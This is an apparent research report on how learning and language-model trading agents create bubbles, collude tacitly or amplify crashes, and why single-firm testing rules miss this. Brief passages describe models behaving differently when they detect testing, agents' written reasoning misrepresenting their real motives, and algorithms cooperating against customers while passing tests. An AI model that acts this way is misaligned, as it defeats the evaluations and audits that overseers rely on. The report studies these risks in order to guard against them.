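These investors disagreed over a question with several defensible answers, whereas the commentary in Ross and colleagues' market pointed every trader towards the same answer. Common origins therefore seem most dangerous when the information traders receive leaves little room for interpretation. The fund experiment cannot show whether the investors would have learned to coordinate, because they played only once.

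### How reasoning produced bubbles

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market in which expectations partly fulfil themselves. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and the market sets the current price from their forecasts for the next period:

$$p = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05}$$

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. The asset is worth 60, since a forecast of 60 produces a price of exactly 60. But if all the agents forecast 100, the price is 98, so their forecasts appear nearly right. No forecast can exceed 1,000. The agents do not know the formula, but they know the dividend and the interest rate, which is enough to work out the asset's value.

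In an earlier experiment with people, five of six groups produced bubbles. Saxena and colleagues tested 15 language models, with six copies of one model in each market:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubble in every run | o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| Bubble in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini |
| Forecasts at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |

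One of these models, Qwen3-14B, has a setting that makes it reason in writing before it answers. It produced no speculative bubbles in 40 runs with the setting off, but produced them in all 20 runs with it on. In 19 of those runs, the price rose too fast for rational expectations to explain. Nothing else about the model or the market changed, so the written reasoning must have caused the difference.

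Reasoning seems to help a moderately capable model notice that a price is rising at an increasing rate and extend the curve. When Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off but told Qwen3-14B to consider curved trends, bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs. The most capable models calculated the asset's value as 60 and stuck to it. More reasoning can therefore make a market less stable, at least until the model is good enough to value the asset correctly.

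Mixing models made the outcome much harder to predict. One market contained six different models, of which only two produced bubbles on their own. In 50 runs with the same set-up, it produced a bubble 52% of the time. In 12% of runs, the bubble followed a fairly calm first half of 25 periods.

The models that forecast 60 on their own stopped doing so among trend followers. Saxena and colleagues put a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began at 60, but their forecasts were poor, so they switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini followed it cautiously, and bubbles took an average of 9.2 periods to form, compared with 6.6 in markets of Qwen3-14B alone. Gemini tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and bubbles lost half their height in 5.9 periods instead of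 8.6.

The agents adapted to one another even though their weights were fixed, so this experiment fits the concern about interacting traders better than the one-off fund decision does. Unlike traders, however, the agents earned points for accurate forecasts and never held the asset, so none of them lost money when a bubble burst. An agent that thought the price was too high had no reason to bet against it, whereas a trader might. Each agent's forecast also made up a sixth of the average, which gave it far more influence than most traders have.

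### What the agents write about their trades

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) gave the agents real positions. Twenty copies of one model, or 12 copies each of two models, traded shares of one stock for 20 rounds. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. They told the agents that a share was always worth exactly 14.

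Prices still rose above 14 on average before falling back. Like many human investors, the agents expected recent price rises to continue and were more likely to sell after the price had risen above what they had paid. Ouyang and Sui suspect the agents acquired these habits from human writing.

Before each trade, the agents updated notes on their plans and what they had learned. Another language model scored these notes for 20 possible explanations of bubbles, from herding to overconfidence. When the price was above 14, the agents wrote much more about following the trend and buying an overpriced share to resell it. Many knew the share was too expensive and planned to sell before the price fell. This resembles the bubble-building that reinforcement learners discovered by trial and error, but these agents could have taken the idea from their training text.

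The notes also predicted behaviour. An agent whose plans leaned towards buying was about 20 percentage points more likely to buy than one whose plans leaned neither way. The notes may not explain that behaviour, though. Ren and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's stated reasons can misrepresent why it acted or which information mattered. They rank an agent's own account lowest on their scale of evidence, below records that the agent cannot alter.

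Changing the agents' instructions gives better evidence about causes. When Ouyang and Sui told every agent to chase trends, the price (apparently an average) rose from about 17 to 22, and when they told every agent to focus on the share's value, it fell to about 15. Instructions aimed at many of the other explanations, such as herding, had little effect.

That sensitivity to wording weakens any claim about how language-model traders behave in general. Anand and colleagues also found that fewer investors left when they removed all mention of a fund and of money from the prompt. Two firms using the same model could therefore get quite different traders by writing different prompts. If both firms copied the same published prompt, its wording would become another common influence on their trades.

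### Cooperation between language models

The main evidence on cooperation comes from sellers of goods. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, whose study Anand and colleagues cite, showed that pricing agents built on language models learn to collude when they compete repeatedly. Such agents may also need far fewer rounds than Q-learners to collude, judging by the language-model pairs in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Presumably a language model does not have to discover that price wars hurt both sides, because this appears many times in its training text.

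If traders built on language models began cooperating sooner, the objection that learning takes too long would no longer apply, but noise in market prices would still make a speculator's task harder than a seller's.

An investigator can read a language model's reasoning to look for collusion. But if stated reasons can misrepresent why an agent acted, its notes can neither prove nor rule out collusion, whether or not they mention a rival. The forced price cut from the Q-learning experiments would still be the more reliable test, because it measures what the other agent does.

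### How many similar traders make a crash?

Similar decisions become dangerous when the resulting orders are large compared with what the market can absorb. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) estimated this threshold. They asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what they would do with 300 shares after various price changes, and collected nine answers for each situation.

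Luna never traded without news. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its shares were already worth less than it had paid. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market of agents that bought and sold with these measured probabilities. Each agent made a decision every 240 seconds. The share was worth $100, and value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below that. An outside trader sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The price should fall until the value traders are buying at the same rate, which takes a drop of $2.50, or 2.5%. In the simulation without agents, it fell by 2.6%.

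With agents in the market, the same sale often caused a fall of at least 5%:

| Model | Agents | Runs with a fall of at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 200 | 32% |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 94% |
| Gemini | 600 | 58% |
| Gemini | 800 | 92% |

Luna's agents made no difference. The numbers are small because the speed of selling matters more than the total sold. A 5% fall requires sales of about 400 shares a second, and the outside seller already supplies half of that. The 160 agents together hold only 48,000 shares, but if each sold 300 within one 240-second cycle, they would supply the remaining 200 or so a second.

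The agents also made the price fall further in a larger shock, modelled on the Flash Crash of 2010. The price fell by 9.2% without them, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800.

Wang and Saxena tested two controls that do not depend on the language model. One froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually fast fall. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost more than 3%. With 400 agents, these controls prevented the extra damage. The loss limit worked by keeping the agent out of the market. An ordinary stop-loss order sells automatically after a fall, so it could well have the opposite effect.

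The existing American safeguard for individual shares did less well. It keeps the price within a band around its recent average and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. In 300 runs in which the agents sold after the same false news report, it never triggered a pause.

The crash thresholds are rough estimates. When Wang and Saxena resampled the nine answers for each situation, the proportion of runs in which the agents caused a crash ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents. The simulated agents also could not reconsider during a crash, whereas a real language model might treat the share as cheap once its price had fallen, as Gemini's measured answers sometimes suggest.

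Such numbers of agents are now plausible among small investors, though banks and funds remain cautious. Wang and Saxena cite the broker Robinhood, which reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. Those accounts hold many different shares, and the simulated market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share, so a few hundred agents could not have this effect on a large company. They could matter if many of them held shares in the same small company.

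### Would newer models be steadier?

Developers replace language models quickly, so most of these results describe models that few people would choose for trading now. Ouyang and Sui's experiment shows how much a new version can change. The typical gap between the price and the share's value of 14 was:

| Older version | Typical error | Newer version | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
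| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |

The three models that forecast 60 in Saxena and colleagues' market were also among the more advanced in that study. This is a reason to expect fewer of the simplest bubbles, in which identical agents fail to work out what an asset is worth.

A model's behaviour among copies of itself is a limited guide to markets with several kinds of trader. Gemini 3 Flash forecast perfectly among copies of itself but joined the bubble when the other traders followed trends, and did so better than GPT-5 Mini. In Ouyang and Sui's paired markets, adding a more accurate model sometimes reduced the mispricing, but some pairs did about as badly as the worse model alone.

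Some of the newer models may also have been helped by prior knowledge of the experiment. Most of the advanced models that Saxena and colleagues tested recognised the original 2008 experiment or its main result. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the pricing formula, although nobody had given it one. None of the models could say how high the original bubbles had gone, so they were probably not reproducing the results from memory. But real shares have no published experiment or agreed formula for their value, so valuing them is much harder than calculating 60 or 14 correctly.

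## Why do tests of a single system miss these behaviours?

European law makes each trading firm responsible for its algorithms' effect on the market, but leaves each firm to check that effect on its own. A firm can test its own system thoroughly and still know little about how it will behave alongside competitors' systems that were not part of the test. Limits on order size, speed and losses contain many failures, whatever the cause, but several systems can together cause harm even if each stays within its limits.

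### What a firm must do before trading

The main European rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. A firm's testing must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress. A new algorithm typically goes through these steps:

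1. The firm runs a backtest to see whether the strategy would have made money. Firms do this for commercial reasons, since RTS 6 does not mention backtests.
2. It runs a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm reads the exchange's data correctly and that its orders interact with the exchange's system as intended.
3. It tests the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. The firm can build this itself or use one from an exchange or a software supplier.
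4. It sets limits on how many assets the algorithm can trade, how many exchanges it can use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up.
5. A person chosen by senior management approves the launch.

Once the algorithm is trading, the firm must monitor it in real time, receive alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately. Every year, the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the peak number of messages and twice the peak trading volume of the previous six months.

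Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority checked how ten firms that trade with their own money apply them. According to its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), some firms tested algorithms on invented scenarios, some on past periods of market stress, and some on both. Firms then sent small pilot trades to the real market. All ten had adequate controls on outgoing orders, but some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few kinds of market.

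In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing acknowledges that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI, and tells national supervisors to check whether firms consider their use of AI in their annual reviews. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

The main American counterpart, the Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must block orders that exceed credit limits or look like mistakes, and their chief executives must certify the controls every year. The rule does not require anyone to test the algorithm itself, but FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, does. Its *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* (2015) says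 that firms must have procedures for testing any algorithm they use, and suggests a separate test environment and a small pilot. It also recommends monitoring how several algorithms interact. Its examples include a firm accidentally trading with itself, but do not include a firm's algorithms learning from a rival's.

American regulators have not settled how their rules apply to AI agents. In June 2026, two members of Congress asked the SEC what safeguards, if any, it requires when such agents trade on brokers' platforms (Foster and Sherman, 2026). The CFTC, which regulates futures, scheduled a public discussion of a similar question for 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

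### Recorded prices do not react

A backtest replays recorded prices, so nothing a new system does can change them. The two market makers each earn $2.00 a period by quoting a spread of 4 cents. If one of them tests a 3-cent spread against 100 periods of its rival's recorded quotes, which are all 4 cents, it wins every order and earns $300, compared with $200 for staying at 4 cents.

Suppose the market maker then tries this in the real market, and its rival retaliates after one period, so that both end up quoting 1 cent. The market maker earns $3.00 once and $0.50 in each of the other 99 periods, for a total of $52.50. A firm can improve its backtest by subtracting an estimate of its own price impact, but the backtest still would not predict the rival's retaliation.

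Pilot trades take place in a market that reacts to them, but a pilot small enough to be safe may be too small to trigger the collective behaviour. In simulations with little noise, Dou and colleagues' speculators did not react to a very small unexpected order, only to larger ones.

Backtests are even less reliable for language-model traders, because the model's training text may describe the test period. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which such traders' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51–62% lower in periods after their training data ended. A backtest on earlier years could therefore more than double a trader's apparent Sharpe ratio.

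### Secret rivals and too many combinations

A simulation could include rivals that react, but real rivals keep their programs secret, so a firm has to use copies of its own system or guess what the others are like. Copies can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was steady among copies of itself but not among trend followers.

Even if firms shared their programs, there would be too many combinations to test. If ten firms each have five versions of their system, they can form 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 markets. At one minute per simulation, testing every market would take more than 18 years. Testing each version alone can't replace testing them together, because the instability that one trend follower adds depends on how many others are present.

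A random sample would find common problems quickly. If 1% of the combinations were dangerous, 300 simulations would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 100,000 were dangerous, the same chance would require about 300,000 simulations, which would take about seven months. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of combinations, because a firm can't sample programs it doesn't have.

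### Dangerous conditions are rare

Suppose a system behaves badly only when the price falls 5% within minutes, which happens on average once in 1,000 trading days. A year of data has a 22% chance of including such a day, and five years of data have a 71% chance.

A learning system also gets little training on rare conditions. After five updates in a given situation, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has moved its estimate only about 41% of the way from its starting value to the true value. So a system could perform well on every ordinary day while its estimates for a crash are still mostly arbitrary.

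Some firms in the FCA's review dealt with this by replaying periods of stress and adding new ones soon after they happened. This is useful, but a replay shows only how traders reacted to one another at the time, not how they would have reacted to the new system.

The annual test at double volume mainly checks whether a firm's systems can keep up. The fund's selling program in the Flash Crash sold in proportion to trading volume. At twice the volume it would have sold twice as fast, as its designers intended, so it would have passed a capacity test.

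### The tested system does not stay the same

Firms must test an algorithm again after a substantial update, but it is not always clear when learning counts as one. ESMA says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

Suppose a firm retrains its system every night and runs new tests only if the typical order size has changed by at least 10% since the previous day. If each retraining raises the order size by 1%, the firm never runs the tests, even though the order size doubles within 70 trading days. The firm could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested instead of the previous night's.

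If ten firms each update their trading systems once a week, the combination of systems in the market changes about twice every trading day. RTS 6 does not require a firm to repeat its tests when a rival's system changes, and the firm would seldom know about the change.

Ren and colleagues point out that existing oversight assumes an approved system will respond to the same inputs in the same way until the firm replaces it. A language-model trader can break that assumption without any software update, because its memory changes and its answers to identical inputs vary. American bank supervisors issued new guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, but it does not cover AI agents. Some language models also behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) cited evidence of this as a reason to prepare for AI that is harder to evaluate.

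### When cooperation passes the test

Tacit cooperation can look like success to the firm that runs the test. Suppose the market maker in the earlier example tries both spreads in the real market, at full size, for 100 periods each. It earns $200 with the 4-cent spread and $52.50 with the 3-cent spread, so the firm chooses 4 cents. The firm has measured its profits correctly, and nobody at the firm needs to intend to cooperate. But customers pay the two market makers $400 over the 100 periods, compared with $102 when one undercuts the other.

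The 4-cent version looks ideal to a risk manager because its profits are steady and its orders are unremarkable. The firm could recognise the cooperation only if it knew what it could earn under competition, and it has no commercial reason to find out.

Existing checks on conduct are unlikely to help. Firms must monitor their own orders for signs of market manipulation, but a spread that every market maker quotes would probably not stand out. The FCA also found that during testing some firms focused on whether an algorithm worked, and considered its conduct more thoroughly only after it had traded.

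### Limits that work whatever the cause

A trading firm could reply that it doesn't need to predict every failure if it can contain the damage. RTS 6 already requires firms to block orders whose price, value or size falls outside set bounds. If a strategy repeats too many times, the firm's system must disable it until a staff member turns it back on. ESMA adds that traders should not be able to override the strictest blocks on their own.

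This is a strong reply, because such limits work even when nobody understands why a system is misbehaving. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes, stopping each agent from trading after a 3% loss prevented the extra damage. But limits on individual firms work much better against some failures than others:

| Failure | Do limits on each firm prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A system sends an order 100 times too large | Yes, if the size limit is sensible |
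| A system repeats the same trade in a loop | Yes, after a set number of repeats |
| A system keeps losing money | They cap the loss |
| Many systems each sell a permitted amount at once | Not reliably |
| Many market makers withdraw at once | No |
| Market makers all keep their spreads wide | No |

Suppose a market can absorb sales of 60,000 shares a minute without a sharp fall, and ten firms each have a limit of 10,000. If they all sell as much as they can, together they sell 100,000 shares a minute, though no firm exceeds its limit. A limit of 6,000 would prevent this, but it would also restrict each firm on ordinary days, when few of the others are selling. A firm has little reason to lower its own limit to guard against what its rivals might do.

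RTS 6 does require firms to adjust their risk limits as liquidity changes, which should reduce their combined sales if they do it quickly enough. But FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which describes how well American brokers comply with the rule of the same name, lists firms that set limits without considering how much liquidity was available or how long it would take to recover.

Emergency shutdowns can also add to the problem. European firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and one market maker among many can probably do this. But if most of them withdraw in the same minute, customers may have nobody to trade with, even though every firm followed its own safety plan. A market-wide halt could prevent trades at absurd prices while they are gone, but no single trading firm can order one.

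Limits are least useful against cooperation, because cooperating traders tend to stay further from them. Speculators who cooperate place smaller orders than they would if they competed, and market makers with wide spreads are less likely to reach a loss limit. A firm could tighten all its limits without narrowing the spread.

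## What can tests of a whole simulated market show?

A simulated market can show that trading systems can cooperate or destabilise prices together, and under which conditions they do so, but it cannot show that they never will. Testers also have to measure more than volatility, because it can be exactly the same in a market that amplifies price moves and in one that dampens them.

### Building a market in software

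Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in *ABIDES*, describe a free simulator that can run tens of thousands of traders at once. An order passes through it like this:

1. A trader wakes at a scheduled time, or receives a message, and decides on an order.
2. The simulator delays the order to allow for the trader's computing time and its distance from the exchange. A trader that needs 10 microseconds to decide can therefore overtake one that started 30 microseconds earlier but needs 50.
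3. A simulated exchange matches the order under price-time priority, and any unfilled part joins the order book.
4. The exchange reports the trade, and other traders can react.

Most orders come from background traders with simple fixed rules. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes two kinds in ABIDES. Zero-intelligence traders place largely random orders based on a rough estimate of the asset's value, and heuristic belief learning traders use recent orders to judge which prices are likely to lead to a trade. The asset's true value can follow real historical prices or a random path that drifts back towards an average and occasionally jumps.

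Adding several learners to a simulated market is harder than adding one. An earlier extension of ABIDES let only one learner pause the market, observe it and trade. If several learners could pause it separately, one might see the effect of another's order before choosing its own in the same round. *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) solves this with a single program that pauses the whole market, collects every learner's observations before any of them acts, and then releases their orders in a fixed sequence.

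Speed is the other obstacle. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs thousands of markets in parallel on a graphics processor. With ten learning market makers and ten learning execution systems, training was 200 to 240 times as fast as in a version that ran the market on ordinary processors.

Mohl and colleagues use a year of real orders for Amazon shares, about 400 million, to stand in for background traders. At each step, the simulator shuffles the learners' new orders, adds the next batch of recorded ones and matches them all. The recorded orders are realistic, but they cannot react to the learners, so part of the problem with backtests remains. Mohl and colleagues suggest replacing the recorded orders with a model that generates new ones, or removing the recorded orders once the learners have finished training.

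### Does it resemble a real market?

Researchers calibrate a simulator by adjusting its background traders until its prices resemble real ones. They usually compare statistics rather than the exact path of prices. In real markets, very large price moves are more common than under a bell curve, the direction of a return is hard to predict from the previous return, and volatile periods cluster. The method in *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) found settings for ABIDES that matched the paper's target data on all three.

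Earlier research had found that many simulated markets failed such checks, so Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019) compiled a catalogue of them in *Get Real*. According to Mohl and colleagues, nearly random traders are enough to explain much of how spreads differ between shares, but reproducing price impact may require more intelligent traders.

The learners can also be unrealistic. Mohl and colleagues' market makers did better than a standard formula but still lost about 0.2 ticks on average, and learned to trade very rarely. One likely reason is that the simulator cancels their unfilled orders at every step, so they keep losing their place in the queue. Because market making loses money on average in this simulation, it is poorly suited to studying whether market makers would leave in a crisis.

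Another check is to simulate a market whose equilibrium is already known. Cheridito and colleagues did this with an extended version of Kyle's model, in which prices should gradually come to reflect the informed trader's knowledge. Prices behaved this way when the researchers restricted the strategies that the learners could use. Learners with more freedom exploited one another's predictable behaviour, and prices continued to differ from the theoretical result. It is hard to tell whether this is a failure of the simulator or a discovery about learning traders.

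### Statistics that miss destabilising traders

Calibrating a simulator to match real volatility does not ensure that its traders affect prices in a realistic way. In Aldridge's model, markets of followers and of contrarians had the same volatility, and the formula for the return in each period shows why:

$$r_t = \beta D_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

where $D_{t-1}$ is 1 after a rise and −1 after a fall, and $\eta_t$ is the effect of news. The traders' effect, $\beta$, is positive in a market of followers and negative in a market of contrarians. Rises and falls are equally common, so in either market the traders push the price up in half of all periods and down in the other half, by the same amount. Only the order of the pushes differs.

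If the traders move the price as much as a typical piece of news does, the two markets compare as follows:

| Statistic | Followers | Contrarians |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility, relative to news alone | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Periods with a fall more than twice the size of typical news | 8% | 8% |
| Moves followed by another in the same direction | 84% | 16% |
| Correlation between one return and the next | +0.58 | −0.58 |

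Aldridge proves that no statistic based only on trading volume and the distribution of single-period returns can separate the two markets. This rules out value-at-risk, a common measure of how much a trader could lose on a bad day. The statistics that do separate them compare one period with the next.

When the traders' effect was a tenth as large as typical news, the simple check of how often moves repeat needed about 2,700 periods to detect it. A better test might need fewer, but Aldridge proves that any test would need at least about 80. Either number is easy to reach in a simulation, where testers can also see which trader placed each order.

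The model leaves out volatility clustering, which makes real markets harder to interpret. In hourly cryptocurrency data with no clear sign of feedback, runs of hourly falls larger than 2% lasted 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with 1.02 to 1.04 if each hour had been independent. A regulator who counted such runs could therefore blame traders for ordinary volatility. Aldridge recommends controlling for volatility first.

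### Provoking the traders

A system may behave well until something unusual happens, so testers also need to create unusual conditions. In a 2024 speech, Hall proposed testing trading networks in simulated markets with several learning agents. He wanted stress tests to reveal how a network reacts, including any hidden tendency to amplify shocks, as well as whether the firm would survive.

One test forces a deviation, as in the earlier experiments. Testers switch learning off and run the simulated market twice from the same saved state with the same random numbers, but in one run they force a market maker to quote a narrower spread for one period. Any difference between the runs must then come from the forced quote. This works only if the change does not alter the random numbers the other traders draw, so the ABIDES simulator gives each trader its own sequence. Nobody could run this experiment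 in a real market because, as Byrd and colleagues point out, a trader cannot both place an order for a million IBM shares at 10 am and not place it.

If testers force one system to narrow its spread, a temporary price war would suggest that the others are punishing it. Testers should also force a wider spread, because pricing algorithms often reacted to a price rise as if it were a cut. They should try deviations of several sizes, since Dou and colleagues' speculators did not react to very small ones.

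Pairing systems from separate training runs shows whether they would still cooperate with a new rival. Suppose testers train ten pairs of market makers, then match each pair's first member with the second member of every other pair, which gives 90 new pairs. If the original pairs quote a 4-cent spread and the new ones quote 1 cent, cooperation depended on a shared history. If the new pairs also quote 4 cents, the market makers probably share a learning bias that they would bring to a real market. Letting the new pairs continue learning would show whether cooperation returns.

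Mohl and colleagues tried a simpler version, matching learned and standard strategies in every combination. The execution system got worse prices from a learned market maker than from one that followed the standard formula, so a test against the formula alone would have made the execution system look too good.

Varying the number of copies in a simulation can reveal a crash before it happens. In the earlier example of trend followers, a £1 shock moves the price by £1.25 with two traders and by £1.67 with four. Dividing one by each of these figures gives 0.8 and 0.6. The result falls by 0.1 with each extra trader, so with ten it would reach zero and the price would move without limit. Real price impact rarely rises in a straight line, so testers should still simulate as many copies as the market might plausibly contain.

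Hall wanted stress tests to use scenarios designed to make the system fail. He cited an image classifier that labelled a panda as a gibbon, with great confidence, after a change to the picture too small for people to see. A tiny change in prices might likewise switch a trading network from "buy" to "strong sell". Testers could simulate a few hundred shocks, keep the ones that cause the deepest falls, alter them slightly and repeat. They would have to limit the size of the shocks, or the search would only show that bigger ones do more harm.

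Such a search works best if shocks similar to a dangerous one are also somewhat dangerous. Hall worries that neural networks do not behave this smoothly, so the search could miss an isolated failure. Testers who have the network's weights can calculate which small changes affect its output most, but a regulator may not have the weights.

Hall also wanted tests to continue after a system starts trading, because a network can forget what it learned and other traders can influence what it learns next. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, show how to include this adaptation in an experiment. They trained 20 separate groups of ten market makers in ABIDES, then introduced a rule that sometimes sent more customers to whoever quoted the narrowest spread. They restarted each group from the same saved state under each version of the rule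 and let it learn for the same length of time. Two versions operated equally often and strongly, but one operated mostly in calm periods and the other at random times.

In all 20 groups, customers in calm periods paid less when the rule concentrated on those periods, by an average of 0.04 ticks. If the timing had made no difference, the chance of seeing this in every group would have been about one in a million. But customers in riskier periods paid more. If Wu and colleagues had switched learning off, they would have measured only the rule's immediate effect, before the market makers changed their quotes in response.

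### Auditing a firm from its own records

A regulator could look for cooperation without a simulator or a copy of anyone's program. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that uses only the prices a firm charged, its sales, and the probability with which its algorithm chose each price. The auditor calculates how much more the firm could have earned by consistently replacing each price with a better one:

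$$R = \max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\bigr]$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in period $t$, $u_t(p)$ is what price $p$ would have earned in that period, and $\sigma$ is a rule that swaps each price for another, such as "charge 3 whenever you charged 4". $R$ is the firm's calibrated regret. Onger and Foscari's market makers reached competitive spreads because they learned to keep their calibrated regret close to zero.

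The two market makers each earn $2.00 a period by quoting 4 cents. Either could have earned $3.00 by quoting 3 cents, so each has a regret of $1.00 a period and fails the test. If both quote 1 cent, neither could have earned more, and both pass.

This calculation assumes that the rival's quotes would have stayed the same. That assumption makes a backtest misleading, but the audit needs it. A firm has high regret if it gives up profit today for fear of retaliation or if it never discovered the better price, so the audit detects both cases without having to distinguish them.

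Comparing the firm's earnings with what the best single price would have earned would be too lenient. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller charges everyone 0.66. Its rival can recognise customers who would pay little and charges them 0.30, while charging everyone else 0.66. The rival could not have earned more with any single price, but it could have by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

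The records do not show what other prices would have sold, so the firm has to try them occasionally. If it chooses a price 1% of the time, the auditor multiplies the sales at that price by 100 to estimate what it would have sold if the firm had always charged it. Such estimates are right on average but very noisy. The amount of data that is enough for the audit is

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2$$

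where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ is the highest one, $\pi$ is the smallest probability with which the firm tries any price, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of error. A firm should pass if its regret is below $r$ and fail if it is above $2r$. With ten prices, each tried at least 1% of the time, a 5% chance of error and $r$ at 5% of the highest price, the audit needs about 6.8 billion periods. At a thousand quotes a second, that is 78 days without a break. The auditor also adds a safety margin for noise, and with less than a quarter of this data, the margin alone would fail a firm whose prices were perfect.

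Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed the need for a firm to try every price. If a firm has never tried a price, the auditor assumes that it would have sold as much as it did at the nearest lower price it tried. A market maker that has only ever quoted 1 cent therefore fails the audit, because the auditor must assume that it would have kept all its orders at 2 cents. If it sometimes tries 2 cents and gets no orders, the auditor can infer that 3 and 4 cents would have attracted none either. The method still needs a lot of data, and the researchers think it suits markets with very frequent transactions.

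Passing the audit shows only that the firm's prices would have been competitive for some plausible level of costs. Hartline and colleagues showed this with two Q-learning sellers that usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, when the best competitive outcome for them was 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's true cost was 0.10, which gave an estimated regret of 0.012. If the auditor accepted that the cost might be 0.30, the estimate fell to 0.003. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would therefore pass if the auditor accepted 0.30 as a possible cost, but fail if the auditor knew the true cost.

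This is a serious weakness when auditing market makers, because much of their cost is the money they lose to better-informed customers. Outsiders cannot easily measure this loss, and it changes from day to day, whereas the audit assumes a fixed cost. An audit of prices can detect cooperation, but it would reveal little about whether a firm's systems might sell together in a crash.

### Official experiments

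In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate a market. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents will act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will compare how the two kinds interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints over time.

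The project's aims include finding out what makes the agents' decisions similar, whether they amplify shocks, and whether interventions change their behaviour. BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report. It lists the project as ongoing and has given no results so far.

Comparing language models with rule-following traders in the same market should help show whether traders that use the same model make similar decisions. But the published plans do not mention reinforcement learners, so the project may reveal more about traders like Hall's Val than about traders like Flo, which learn from one another. Its agents also manage portfolios, so the results may not apply to market makers.

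The Bank of England has also tested how real firms would behave together. In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, which was under way when Hall spoke, the Bank asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same severe market shock. It worked out the combined effect of their answers, then asked them to respond again with that effect in mind. No firm had to show its plans to its competitors.

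A similar exercise could work for learning traders, but a questionnaire would not be enough, because a firm may not know what its neural network would do. Each firm could instead run its system on the scenario and send the orders to the Bank, which would calculate new prices and send them back. After enough rounds, the systems would be reacting to one another while their programs stayed private. The firms would have to trust the Bank with their orders, and the Bank would have to check that those orders came from the systems the firms really use.

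### Why a clean result proves little

Hartline and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". Their example is Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests because the software detected the test conditions. A trading system could similarly pass its tests without anyone intending to cheat, if it behaves well in the kinds of market that simulators produce but badly elsewhere.

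Harmful behaviour in a simulation also needs checking, because the market's design may have caused it. Whenever the new rule was inactive, the main version of Wu and colleagues' market divided customers equally among the market makers, regardless of their quotes. Quoting a narrower spread then attracted no extra customers, so wide spreads were almost inevitable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested markets in which some customers always looked for the best quote.

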